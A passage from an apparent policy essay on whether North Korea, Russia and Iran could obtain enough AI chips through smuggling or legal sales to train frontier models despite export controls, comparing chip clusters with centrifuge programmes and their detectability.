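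The documented cases of suspected smuggling to China alone add up to nearly 300,000 chips. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Another case involved about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. Many of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

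Ten thousand H100-equivalents would be about 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled to China, so a North Korean purchase could be hard to pick out from the existing trade. Dealers told reporters that Chinese companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that size, North Korea would need 33 to 50 orders. Some of them would very likely be discovered, but often only after the chips had arrived. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, and North Korea already has brokers there who buy goods in their own names. Epoch AI counted only chips bound for China, so its estimate doesn't cover any later shipments from China to other countries.

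The supply of chips in China may also be growing through legal sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate by some researchers that American rules announced by early 2026 would let Chinese buyers have just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips. It doubts that the United States could audit the chips once they were in China.

### Chips and centrifuges

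North Korea escaped the controls on centrifuge parts largely by learning to make the parts itself, but it is very unlikely to do the same with AI chips. Its engineers could copy the centrifuges Khan had sold them, which had fairly few parts that were hard to make. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and the factory that makes it needs hundreds of specialised machines, many of them from a single supplier. An engineer who took apart an H100 would learn a good deal about its design but very little about how to manufacture it.

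China shows how hard it is to make advanced AI chips, even with a large chip industry, a huge budget and a strong motive. American rules would let it buy more than twice as many H200s as the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, judged Huawei to be at least one to two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is impossible today because it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed.

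A state can sometimes make up for weaker technology by using more of it. If it lacks the best steel for its centrifuges, it can build more of them, which is only a nuisance if it has cheap labour and plenty of space. The same works for older chips made elsewhere. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, has about a third of the H100's performance, so some 32,000 A100s would do the work of 10,000 H100s. They would also use more electricity and give off more heat, which would make them easier to find. North Korea has no known factory that could make even an A100.

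North Korea ran its enrichment program for years before outsiders could say where all of it was. The 10,000-chip cluster would also be harder to hide because it would use far more power. The original plant at Yongbyon would draw less than 0.3 megawatts on average, even at 150 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, about three times what a modern centrifuge needs. The cluster would draw about 8 megawatts and give off about 30 times as much heat as the plant.

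Chips have one advantage over centrifuges for a state in a hurry. Enrichment yields material for a few bombs a year, and each warhead uses up its share. A trained model can be copied without limit, so the cluster has to complete only one training run. Another government that found the site after that run could destroy the chips, but the state could still have the model.

### Russia and Iran

Russia's economy was worth about 2.2 trillion dollars in 2024, roughly eighty times North Korea's, and it earned more than 400 billion from exports. A gigawatt data centre would cost less than a tenth of that export revenue and use about 0.6 percent of Russia's electricity. Russia also has strong mathematicians and programmers, although many have left since 2022, and its companies Sberbank and Yandex train their own language models.

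A shortage of chips, rather than of money or power, would stop Russia from attempting even the first case. Its own factories are about two decades behind TSMC, and 1.5 million H100-equivalents is more than twice what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved to China in all the years to 2025. The second case, the hidden cluster, needs far fewer chips. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers worth about $300 million. That model normally holds eight AI chips, which would make nearly 9,000, close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection starts to fail. If the records are right, one middleman supplied a sanctioned state with almost enough chips for the second case within half a year.

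Iran falls between the two. Its economy is about a fifth the size of Russia's. A gigawatt site would cost most of a year's oil income, but Iran could afford the hidden cluster without stolen money. It generates perhaps fifteen times as much electricity as North Korea but has had serious shortages in summer, when data centres need the most cooling. Its universities train capable engineers, though many emigrate, and its trading companies have spent decades buying restricted goods through the Gulf.

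A halt would put different pressure on each of them. MIRI argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both, and Russia now depends heavily on China. Beijing could therefore put strong pressure on Moscow if it chose to. But Russia can veto Security Council resolutions, and its nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, would make a strike on its hardware, the coalition's last resort, far more dangerous than a strike on Iran, which American aircraft bombed in 2025.
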